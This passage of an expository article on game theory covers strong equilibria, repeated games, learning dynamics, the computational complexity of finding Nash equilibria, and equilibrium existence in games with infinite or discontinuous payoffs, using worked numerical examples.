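| **Stay silent** | 10 | 1 |
| **Confess** | 11 | 6 |

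Confessing is better whatever the other suspect does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess and get 6 each. But the two could switch to silence together and get 10 each. This equilibrium is not strong, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

The contribution game has the same defect, but it takes a group of at least eleven agents to expose it. If m agents start giving together, each gives up 1 and gets back 0.1m, so ten agents break even, while eleven end up with 1.1 each instead of 1. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, call an equilibrium k-strong if no group of up to k agents can all gain by changing their strategies together, so "nobody gives" is 10-strong but not 11-strong.

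Any one of the eleven could go back to keeping and get 2 instead of 1.1, so their plan collapses unless something binds them to it. Some game theorists therefore count only group moves that the members would have no reason to abandon in turn. An equilibrium that survives all such moves is called coalition-proof, and "nobody gives" is coalition-proof. Blagojević and Schütte use a much stricter test, under which no member of a group may gain from a joint move, even if other members lose by it. "Nobody gives" fails that test for groups of two, since one agent gains 0.1 when the other gives.

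Strong equilibria in which any agent randomises are rare. Braggion and colleagues proved that the games that have one form a set of measure zero. Two-player zero-sum games are again an exception, and all their equilibria are strong because no joint move can benefit both players. In hawk-dove, the two equilibria in which one animal takes all the food are strong and the symmetric one is not, so stability against groups doesn't guarantee fairness either.

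A binding agreement can provide what a strong equilibrium requires. In Fligler's example, the suspects sign a contract under which anyone who confesses serves six extra years. Confessing then gives a payoff of 5 against a silent partner and 0 against one who confesses. Silence is better in both cases, so nobody serves the extra years. In the contribution game, a penalty of slightly more than 0.9 for keeping would have the same effect. But such a contract changes the game, and somebody has to enforce it.

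### Playing again and again

Repeating the game can take the place of a contract. Suppose the thousand agents play the contribution game round after round, each with a new unit every time, and everyone sees who gave. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. A high δ means the agents are patient, or that another round is likely.

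Let every agent follow this rule: give as long as everyone has always given, and once anybody has kept their unit, keep for ever after. An agent that breaks the rule gets 100.9 instead of 100 in that round, a gain of 0.9. In each later round it gets 1 instead of 100, a loss of 99. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

0.9 ≤ 99(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 99δ/(1 − δ),

which is the same as δ ≥ 1/111. Agents who care even one per cent as much about the next round as about this one will all give. The threat is credible, because once giving has stopped, no agent gains by starting again alone.

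The condition is an instance of what game theorists call the folk theorem. Each agent can secure a certain payoff even when all the others try to hold it down, and in the contribution game this payoff is 1. According to the version in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than this level can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, if the agents are patient enough. The rule above uses a simpler method, reverting to the equilibrium of the single round, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman.

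Repetition helps even against groups that deviate together. Aumann showed that if agents care only about their long-run average, a set of payoffs can come from a strong equilibrium of the repeated game exactly when, in the single game, the rest of the society can stop any group from getting more for all its members. In the contribution game, a payoff of 100 each meets this condition, because if the other agents stop giving, even a group of 999 can secure no more than 99.9 each.

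But repetition also makes the selection problem far worse. "Nobody gives" is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. Another equilibrium has 600 agents who always give and get 60 each, while the other 400 never give and get 61, provided that the 600 would all stop if one of them did. With g regular givers, the condition on patience becomes δ ≥ 9/(g − 1), so at δ = 0.9 any number of givers from 11 to 1,000 is possible. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that if the equilibrium must not depend on the exact value of δ, the set of possible payoffs is smaller but still large.

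If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody gives in that round. Giving in the round before then can't encourage others to give later, so nobody gives in that round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a slight chance that some players are irrational can restore cooperation in a long finite game. But by varying the kind of irrationality, they could again obtain any payoff that the folk theorem allows.

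The threshold of 1/111 also holds only if nobody makes mistakes. If each of the thousand agents accidentally keeps its unit once in a thousand rounds, the chance that at least one does so in any given round is about 63 per cent, and giving would soon end permanently. Punishing only the agents who kept their units is less fragile, but it has limits too. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers large populations in which some agents may be of a type that never contributes. Voluntary contributions then fail even if the society can reward contributors, though they are possible if it can fine those who don't contribute.

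It may also be hard to see who gave. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that in large games where agents see only noisy signals that reveal little about any one individual, repetition achieves no more than a series of approximate equilibria of the single round. An agent that gives with probability q could gain 0.9q by stopping, so there can be only a little giving in a close approximation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation is impossible if the information that the signals carry per agent is much smaller than the agents' impatience.

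## Can self-interested agents find their equilibrium?

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but agents still have to reach it. The obvious method is for players to take turns switching to their best reply, but this fails in matching pennies. Suppose both coins show heads. The second player, who wants the coins to differ, switches to tails, and the first, who wants them to match, follows. The second then goes back to heads, the first follows again, and the cycle can repeat for ever.

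Agents could instead learn from experience. In a procedure called fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has used each option and plays a best reply to the mixed strategy with those frequencies. In matching pennies the players keep cycling through the same choices, but the frequency of each option approaches one half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

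### A game in which learning never settles

Some game theorists conjectured that fictitious play would lead to an equilibrium in every game. Shapley gave a counterexample in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). Two agents each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first gets 1 if the numbers match. The second gets 1 if its number is one below the first's, or if it chooses 3 and the first chooses 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses each number with probability 1/3 and gets 1/3 on average.

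Suppose both agents start at 1. The second moves to 3 and the first follows, then the second moves to 2 and the first follows, and finally the second returns to 1 and the first follows. An agent in fictitious play changes its number only when a new one does better against the other's whole record of play, so each pair of numbers lasts for a run of rounds. Shapley proved that the runs grow exponentially. Eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and a full circuit takes about ten times as long as the last. Each run then makes up nearly a third of the history by the time it ends, so the frequencies never settle.

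The failure doesn't depend on exact payoffs, tie-breaking or whether the agents move together or in turn, but it does depend on where they start. Ganzfried (2022) found in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* that about a third of random mixed starts lead to the equilibrium in one such game. Foster and Young showed in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that fictitious play can fail even when agents want to coordinate, but that agents who gradually forget the past and make small random errors do coordinate in the long run.

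### Agents who don't know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no uncoupled rule always leads agents to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Fictitious play is uncoupled, and so is almost any rule for agents who can see what others do but don't know their payoffs.

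Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns rules that work in continuous time, where each agent's strategy changes at a rate that depends smoothly and deterministically on the current strategies. The games all have exactly one equilibrium, which should make it easier to find. A successful rule must reach that equilibrium from every starting point, and every small displacement from it must die away at a definite rate. Hart and Mas-Colell gave examples of games for which no uncoupled rule can do this if the same rule must also work for all games with nearly the same payoffs. They did not assume that the agents are rational or that they try to raise their payoffs.

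In one of the examples, three agents in a ring each play left or right, and each wants to differ from the next. An agent gets 1 for playing right when the next plays left, and a for playing left when the next plays right, where a is close to 1 and may vary between agents. An agent is indifferent between left and right only if the next one plays left with probability a/(1 + a). Each agent's equilibrium probability therefore depends on the payoffs of the agent before it, not on its own payoffs.

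Suppose every a is 1, so that in equilibrium all three agents play left half the time, and agent B drifts to 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. If the agent before B had an a of 0.51/0.49, this would be the equilibrium, and B would have to stay at 0.51. B does not know the other agent's payoffs, so it cannot tell the two games apart and must stay at 0.51 in both. The same is true of the other two agents, so none of the three corrects its own small errors.

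In a smooth system, the strengths of these self-corrections add up to the sum of the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink. That sum is zero here, and it would be negative if all small displacements shrank, so at least one kind does not die away.

A rule that moved every agent directly toward the equilibrium would succeed, but it would require knowing everyone's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell also point out that uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, perhaps because each agent in such a game can infer the other's payoffs from its own.

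Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. For example, an agent can repeat its choice if everyone did the same thing in both rounds and its own choice was a best reply, and otherwise pick at random. Play then stops changing only at a pure equilibrium. But this random search may take very long. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) that for some fixed ε, uncoupled agents who each have two options need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents, even to reach an ε-equilibrium.

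Giving agents extra memory, but no randomness, only partly solves the problem. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which the agents use all their options, some rule with additional internal variables converges to that equilibrium when play starts nearby. But every rule of the kind the paper studies fails to reach equilibrium in some other game.

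### Regret and correlated equilibrium

Simple uncoupled rules do lead to a looser kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint lottery over everyone's choices in which each agent, told only its own part, wants to play that part.

In Shapley's game, suppose a lottery picks one of the six pairs in the circuit, (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2) and (2,1), with equal probability, and tells each agent its own move. If the first agent is told to play 1, the second has been told to play 1 or 3 with equal probability. Playing 1 or 3 then matches half the time and playing 2 never matches, so the first agent can't gain by disobeying. The calculation is similar for every other instruction. Each agent gets 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium, because the lottery avoids the three pairs in which both get 0. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in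 which the agents' moves are independent.

In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell published a rule that leads to such lotteries. After each round, an agent calculates how much more it would have earned if it had used a different option every time it used its latest one. If the difference is positive, it is the agent's regret, and the agent switches to the other option with a probability proportional to that regret. Otherwise it repeats its choice. If all agents follow this rule in any finite game, the frequencies of the combinations they play approach the set of correlated equilibria. They need no mediator because they all react to the same history, which links their choices. The frequencies may keep moving within the set instead of settling on one equilibrium.

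Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a law of conservation of coordination, which says there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in how agents reach it. In a Nash equilibrium, agents choose independently, so the coordination would have to come from how they reach it.

### Agents who know everything

The theorem of 2003 leaves open whether agents who know all the payoffs could always reach equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games they cannot, if their rule has to meet three conditions:

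- The agents' next strategies depend continuously, and without chance, on their current ones.
- Agents who are at any equilibrium stay there.
- One can assign a height to every list of strategies, varying continuously, so that the agents always move downhill when they are not in equilibrium. Equilibria that form a connected set must all have the same height.

The proof uses a game with three options per player in which the equilibria form a closed loop. Under the three conditions, every list of strategies would move towards this loop. The movement would squeeze the set of all lists, which is solid like a ball, into a thin tube around the loop without tearing it. This is impossible because the tube forms a ring with a hole in the middle, and a ball has no such hole.

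A loop of equilibria depends on a coincidence in the payoffs, and a small change to them would break it up. Milionis and colleagues therefore also considered ε-equilibria, which still form a ring after such a change. They showed that if agents must stay put at every ε-equilibrium, the impossibility holds for a set of games with positive measure. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), gives about 0.09 as the largest ε for which the argument works when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

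The third condition is demanding. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom had worked on the 2023 theorem, call its counterexample "somewhat unsatisfying" in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. If agents only have to end up at some equilibrium, they can follow a trivial rule that works in every game, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. In games without coincidences among the payoffs, this rule can even meet all three conditions. But the agents must know where the equilibrium is before they start, so the rule's usefulness depends on how hard the equilibrium is to find.

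### The end of the line

Imagine a huge set of numbered rooms. Each has at most one way in and at most one way out, and a quick computer program gives the neighbours of any room. You start in a room with a way out but no way in, and the puzzle is to find another room with only one door.

The walk must end at a room with no exit, because the number of rooms is finite and you can never return to one you have visited. The first room has no entrance, and you have already used the only entrance to each of the others. But if the room numbers have 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ rooms, and a computer that visits a billion per second could need 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a shortcut that works for all such puzzles.

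PPAD is the class of search problems that one can efficiently translate into this puzzle. Finding an approximate equilibrium is one of them. One proof of Brouwer's theorem cuts a triangle into smaller ones, and it can be read as a walk from one small triangle to the next that ends near a fixed point.

In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved the reverse for games with four or more players, that one can efficiently translate every problem in PPAD into the search for an equilibrium. Finding equilibria in these games is therefore PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. The translation uses games to do arithmetic. In hawk-dove, one animal's payoffs fix the other's probability at 1/3. Similarly, well-chosen payoffs can force one agent's probability to equal the sum or product of two others, and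 a game with enough such agents can represent a whole computation.

Other researchers soon extended the result to three players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended it to two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), and showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete for ε-equilibria if ε must shrink in proportion as the game grows.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds their equilibria, as Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain. It also finds correlated equilibria when the game comes as a table of payoffs. But *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that approximating a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where agents choose points from many-sided solids, which may have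 too many corners to list.

No one has yet proved that PPAD contains hard problems. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then every problem in PPAD is easy. A proof that any of them is hard would therefore settle P versus NP. Lance Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

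### Settling for an approximation

The problem is easier if each player's payoff may fall short of the best available by a fixed ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and n options per player, a random sample of roughly (log n)/ε² choices from any equilibrium strategy approximates it closely enough. An algorithm can therefore try all samples of that size, which takes about n^(log n) steps. This is far fewer than exponentially many but still too many for large games. If n is 1,000, the number of steps is about 10³⁰ with logarithms to base 2.

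Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some fixed ε no method is much faster than this. The proof assumes that solving end-of-the-line puzzles takes nearly exponential time.

Fast methods do exist for larger values of ε. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best guarantee is about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. Even with two players, an agent may be missing nearly a third of the whole range of payoffs. As the number of players grows, the known guarantees approach 1, which is no guarantee at all. Deng and colleagues proved, under Rubinstein's assumption, that this is unavoidable, because for every ε below 1 there is a number of players for which no fast method finds ε-equilibria in all games. Approximation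 can be much easier in large games where each agent has little influence.

Generative AI tools helped Deng and colleagues find and simplify their proof, and AI systems have also proved results of their own in this area. OpenAI proved a conjecture known as PCP for PPAD. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had shown that, if this conjecture is true, reaching a still weaker goal, in which a small share of the players may be far from their best replies, is PPAD-hard. This holds even in simple games where each player has two options and three neighbours.

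In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to decide whether certain logical formulas can be true. Rubinstein's assumption is the counterpart for PPAD. Deng and colleagues explain that the new algorithms do not refute it, because it already allows for speedups as small as those the algorithms achieve.

Computation may also explain why nobody has found a satisfactory learning rule. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule is quick to compute at every step and leads to equilibrium in every game, then all PPAD problems are easy. The conjecture doesn't follow from PPAD-completeness, because a rule with quick steps might need exponentially many of them. They proved a weaker version for rules that have a quickly computable height like the one in the 2023 theorem. Such a rule can exist only if two classes of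 problems that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

### When selfish steps do lead to equilibrium

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal described a large family of games, called congestion games, in which agents find an equilibrium just by improving their own positions. The agents choose among shared facilities, such as roads, and the payoff from using each facility depends only on how many agents use it.

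Suppose three drivers travel from one town to another. The main road takes 10 minutes with one driver on it, 20 with two and 29 with three. The side road always takes 30. Rosenthal's method assigns a number, now called the potential, to each way the drivers can choose their roads. For each road, the method adds the travel time with one driver, the time with two, and so on up to the actual number of drivers on it. The potential is the sum of these totals over all the roads.

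| Drivers on main road | Time on main road | Time on side road | Potential | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 29 | – | 10 + 20 + 29 = 59 | 87 |

If all three start on the side road, the first to switch saves 20 minutes, the second 10 and the third 1, and the potential falls by the same amounts. In every congestion game, a switch changes the potential by exactly as much as it changes the driver's own time. The switch removes the last term of the old road's sum, which is the time the driver was spending there, and adds a last term to the new road's sum, which is the time the driver will now spend.

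Every selfish improvement therefore lowers the potential. There are finitely many ways to distribute the drivers, so the potential cannot fall forever and the improvements must end. When they do, no driver can gain by switching, so the result is a pure equilibrium. Drivers can reach it without knowing the potential or each other's aims.

The potential does not measure the common good. The last driver to switch saves one minute but adds nine minutes to each of the other two drivers' trips, so total travel time rises from 70 to 87 minutes.

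Dov Monderer and Shapley later used the name potential games for all games in which a single function tracks every agent's gains in this way, and showed that they are essentially the same as congestion games. Matching pennies is not a potential game, because its improvement steps go in a circle, and a number that falls at every step cannot return to its starting value. Hawk-dove is a potential game, but its improvement steps end with one animal fighting and the other yielding, not at the equilibrium where each fights one time in three.

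The argument requires agents to move one at a time. If two drivers share one of two identical roads and both switch at once, they will end up sharing the other. With three drivers and two roads there are only eight arrangements, so the process ends after at most seven steps, but in large networks the number of steps can be exponential.

### Is an equilibrium that is hard to find a good prediction?

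Critics think these results undermine Nash equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour. The computer scientist Kamal Jain argues that if your laptop cannot find an equilibrium, the market cannot find it either. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that if the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets, so does the difficulty of finding them. Milionis and colleagues call the concept "fundamentally incomplete" as a description of long-term behaviour. Biggar and colleagues would replace it with the long-run outcomes of a standard learning process, which may be fixed points or cycles.

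Defenders reply that PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games, and that the games people play may be small or, like the drivers' game, have a structure that makes an equilibrium easier to find. This is a fair point, but Chen, Deng and Teng showed that adding slight random noise to the payoffs does not make the hard games easy in general, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

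In experiments reported in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, people repeatedly played games with three options per player, including one game in which learning was predicted to miss the equilibrium. Their choices cycled strongly, as Shapley's work would suggest, but their average play was close to equilibrium. A field study of a lottery also found behaviour near equilibrium. These games were fairly simple, so the results do not answer Jain's objection for a whole economy.

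The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Hart and Mas-Colell note that agents who know their own payoffs and everyone's strategies have enough information to be in equilibrium, but that this information does not guarantee they will reach it. The impossibility results therefore don't undermine equilibrium as a test of whether a state can last, but they do undermine the common assumption that players will eventually reach it. Anyone who relies on that assumption has to show that their game is a potential game, a two-player zero-sum game or another kind in which learning is known to work.

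## What happens when agents have infinitely many options?

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, even if it is hard to find, but that guarantee does not hold when an agent can choose any whole number, any price or any moment to act.

### The larger number wins

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald described a game in which two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and equal numbers give both 0. If the rules forbid numbers above a million, both players name a million and neither can gain by changing. Without such a limit, every number loses to the next one up, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium.

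Randomising does not help. The probabilities in the second player's lottery add up to 1, so some number N is larger than the lottery's result at least 99 per cent of the time. The first player can get an average of at least 0.98 by naming N, and as close to 1 as they like by naming larger numbers. The second player can do the same against any lottery of the first's. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so one of the players is getting 0 or less and could gain almost a full point. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. According to *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011), Wald proved that the minimax theorem fails here.

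Holzman (2024), in *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two Person Win Lose Games*, studied two-player games in which every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. The paper showed that the minimax theorem holds for such a game, and for every smaller game made by removing options, exactly when none of these games has the same structure as the "larger number wins" example.

The set of whole numbers is not compact because it is unbounded, but even a compact set of options does not guarantee an equilibrium. In a game that Jean Ville published in 1938, players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and try to outbid each other, but choosing 1 is worse than choosing some other number, whatever the opponent does. Each player therefore wants to choose a number below 1 but closer to it than the opponent's, just as each player in Wald's game wants to choose the larger whole number.

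### A battle without a value

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published another game with no equilibrium in 1957. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1, ends included. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, describe the game as a battle on two fields. The attacker picks x, sending x units of force to the first field and 1 − x to the second. The defender picks y, sending y to the first field and 1 − y to the second, where the defender has another half unit that cannot leave. The larger force takes each field. The defender has more force in total, so the attacker cannot take both. The attacker gets 1 for taking a field, −1 for losing both, and 0 for tying on one and losing the other. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

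| Defender's choice | What happens | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| y < x | Attacker takes the first field | 1 |
| y = x | Tie on the first field | 0 |
| x < y < x + 1/2 | Attacker takes neither field | −1 |
| y = x + 1/2 | Tie on the second field | 0 |
| y > x + 1/2 | Attacker takes the second field | 1 |

Suppose the attacker picks 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Against y = 1/4, these choices earn −1, 1 and 1, an average of 1/3, and no y makes the average lower. Now suppose the defender picks 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Against this mix, x = 0 earns the attacker an average of (−1 + 0 + 4)/7 = 3/7, and no x earns more. Sion and Wolfe proved that the attacker cannot guarantee an average above 1/3 and that the defender cannot keep the attacker's average below 3/7.

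This gap rules out close approximations to an equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, the attacker's average must be at least 3/7 − ε, or the attacker could gain more than ε by switching. It must also be at most 1/3 + ε, or the defender could do the same. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least 1/21, or about 0.048.

According to *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, the outcome depends on which player gets closer to 1/2 while staying below it. However close one player gets, the other can get closer. If the players can choose only from a grid of evenly spaced numbers, the game is finite and has an equilibrium, but its payoffs depend on the grid. When 1/2 is a grid point, the attacker averages 2/5 in equilibrium, however fine the grid. When it is not, the average is 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on how the grid game treats near-ties on the second field.

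The strategies don't approach an equilibrium either. On grids that include 1/2, the attacker plays 0 and the point just below 1/2 with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. The defender plays 1/2 and the point just below it with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. As the grid becomes finer, the point just below 1/2 approaches 1/2. The attacker could get an average of 3/5 against the defender's limiting strategy by always playing 0, and the defender could cut the average to 1/5 against the attacker's limiting strategy by always playing 1.

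The failure also disappears if the defender's extra force differs slightly from half a unit. With slightly more, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker averages 1/3, and with slightly less, it has one in which the attacker averages 1/2.

### Compact options and continuous payoffs

In 1952 the economist Gérard Debreu and the mathematicians Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published theorems that avoid both kinds of failure. Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* proves that a game with finitely many players has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if every player's options form a compact set and every payoff is continuous.

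The proof follows Nash's proof of 1950. It applies a fixed-point theorem to the rule that assigns to each list of strategies all the best replies to it. With infinitely many options, several steps need the new conditions:

- **Best replies exist.** A continuous payoff reaches its highest value somewhere on a compact set. In Wald's game, by contrast, there is no best reply to a lottery that can produce arbitrarily large numbers, because naming a still larger number always raises the chance of winning.
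- **Lotteries cannot escape.** Two lotteries count as close if they give nearly the same average for every continuous function of the options. If the options are compact, so is the set of lotteries over them. In Wald's game, the lotteries "certainly 1", "certainly 2", "certainly 3" and so on approach no lottery at all.
- **Limits of best replies are best replies.** Expected payoffs change continuously with the lotteries, so the graph of best replies is closed. The grids in the Sion–Wolfe game show what can happen when payoffs jump.

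The set of best replies is convex for the same reason as in a finite game.

Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, but the lotteries over a line segment form a set with infinitely many. Glicksberg extended the theorem to such sets. His proof chooses finitely many points so that every point of the set lies within a small tolerance of one of them. Kakutani's theorem, applied to the mixtures of these points, gives an approximate fixed point, meaning one that lies within the tolerance of the set assigned to it. Because the set of lotteries is compact, these approximate fixed points accumulate at some limit as the tolerance shrinks. The limit is an exact fixed point because the graph is closed.

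Continuity also makes grid approximations reliable. If moving a player's choice to the nearest grid point never changes a payoff by more than ε, then any equilibrium of the grid game is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. This is because an option off the grid is at most ε better than the nearest grid point.

### When players need not randomise

A game with infinitely many options has an equilibrium in pure strategies if each player's options form a compact and convex set, the payoffs are continuous, and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own choice. Quasi-concave means that, for any given payoff level, the choices that yield at least that level form a convex set. When the options lie on a line, such a payoff never falls and then rises again. Under these conditions, each player's set of best replies is convex without any lotteries, so the fixed-point theorem applies directly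 to the options.

In Cournot's model of competing firms, for example, two firms each produce a quantity from 0 to 12, at no cost, and sell at a price of 12 minus the total, or 0 if the total is more than 12. If the rival produces q, a firm's profit rises with its own output up to (12 − q)/2 and never rises beyond that. The best reply to 4 is 4, so both firms producing 4 is an equilibrium.

A simple hiding game has no pure equilibrium. A hider and a seeker each pick a point on a road one kilometre long. The hider's payoff is the square of the distance between them, and the seeker's is minus that. The hider's payoff can peak at both ends of the road, so it is not quasi-concave. No pair of points is an equilibrium, because the seeker would move to the hider's point and the hider would then move away. But the payoffs are continuous, so there must be a mixed equilibrium. In one, the seeker picks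 the middle and the hider picks each end with probability 1/2.

### Why economic payoffs jump

Reny (2020) notes in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* that jumps in payoffs are common in economics. A firm can lose all its customers by pricing slightly above a competitor, a slightly higher bid can win an auction, and a small change in a politician's position can decide an election.

Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of a product and will pay up to 10 for it. They buy from the cheaper of two firms, and half go to each firm if the prices are equal. A unit costs firm A 1 to make and firm B 2. If customers split evenly at a tie, this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies:

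- If the lower price is above 2, a firm that does not already have all the customers gains by undercutting it.
- If the lower price is below 2, either B is selling at a loss, or A has all the customers and could charge slightly more.
- If both charge exactly 2, A earns 50 and could earn almost 100 by charging slightly less.
- If only one firm charges 2, A gains by raising its price if it is that firm, and by undercutting if it is not.

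Approximate equilibria are easy to find. If A charges 1.99 and B charges 2, A earns 99 and could gain less than 1 by changing its price, while B could gain nothing. Raising A's price closer to 2 makes this possible gain as small as we like.

This kind of game has an exact equilibrium in mixed strategies but not in pure ones, though Khan and colleagues list it among games with only approximate equilibria. Suppose A charges 2, while B picks a price between 2 and 3 at random, with all prices equally likely. A earns 100. If A instead charged a price p between 2 and 3, it would earn 100(p − 1)(3 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 2. B cannot make a profit at any price while A charges 2, so neither firm can gain by changing its strategy.

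### Jumps that do no harm

In 1986 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin found conditions under which equilibria of finer and finer grids do approach an equilibrium of the original game, even though payoffs jump. The options must be compact, and Reny describes three further conditions informally:

- Jumps occur only along finitely many diagonal lines, such as "both firms charge the same price".
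- A player loses almost nothing by replacing an exact choice with a random one from a tiny interval around it, whatever the others do.
- The sum of the payoffs is never suddenly lower at one point than at points arbitrarily close to it. When customers move from one firm to another, for instance, one firm's loss is often the other's gain.

The Sion–Wolfe game meets the conditions on diagonals and on the sum of payoffs, since its jumps lie on two lines and its payoffs always sum to zero. It fails the condition on tiny intervals. An attacker who sends nobody to the first field gets 0 against a defender who sends 1/2 there, but an attacker who sends even a tiny force gets −1. The pricing game between firms with unequal costs fails the condition on the sum of payoffs. If B charges 2 and A slightly less, their total profit is almost 100, but if both charge 2, it is 50. That game still has the mixed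 equilibrium above, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

Reny's *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1999) proposed a more permissive condition called better-reply security. Whenever the players' strategies approach a list that is not an equilibrium and their payoffs approach a limit, some player must have a strategy that gives strictly more than that player's limiting payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from the list. A game with this property has a pure equilibrium if the options are compact and convex and the payoffs are quasi-concave.

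Suppose both firms can make the product at no cost and both charge 1. As their prices approach 1, the customers may all go to one firm or split, but at least one firm has a limiting profit of at most 50. That firm could secure 99 by charging 0.99, even if the other firm's price moved slightly. With unequal costs, the condition fails when both firms charge 2. If A's price approaches 2 from below, its profit approaches 100 and B's is 0, and neither firm can secure more than its limiting profit.

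Better-reply security also covers auctions that the condition on the sum of payoffs excludes. Consider two bidders who each value an object at a random amount between 1 and 3. The higher bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose each bids slightly less than 1 if their value is at most 2, and exactly 1 otherwise. As the lower bid approaches 1, each bidder's average payoff approaches 5/8. When it reaches 1, a coin toss decides every auction, and both averages drop to 1/2. But a bidder who always bids 9/8 gets at least 3/4 on average, even if the other bidder's strategy changes slightly.

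Reny's survey gives a short proof for mixed strategies that relies on Nash's theorem. Suppose a game has no equilibrium, and that around each list of mixed strategies there is a small region in which some player can always gain by switching to one of finitely many strategies. Because the set of lists is compact, finitely many of these regions cover it. There is therefore a finite set of strategies such that, at every list, some player can gain by switching to one of them. If the players can use only these strategies, the game is finite and has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. In that equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching to any of these strategies, which is a contradiction.

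Reny acknowledges a trade-off between conditions that are easy to check and conditions that apply widely. Other researchers have continued to weaken the conditions, most recently Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*. Khan and colleagues object that restricting the payoffs "succeeds by assumption where it should succeed by argument", and would rather change the definition of a lottery.

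They also give an example in which such a condition holds but the equilibrium it guarantees is disappointing. Two players always get the same payoff. Each picks a number from 0 to 1, x for the first player and y for the second, and the first player also chooses between two projects. The first project pays each player (2 − x)(2 − y). The second pays each player 1.5(1 + x)(1 + y) if both numbers are below 1, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each gets 4. If they chose the second project and numbers just below 1, each would get almost 6 and could gain almost nothing by changing.

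### Choosing who wins a tie

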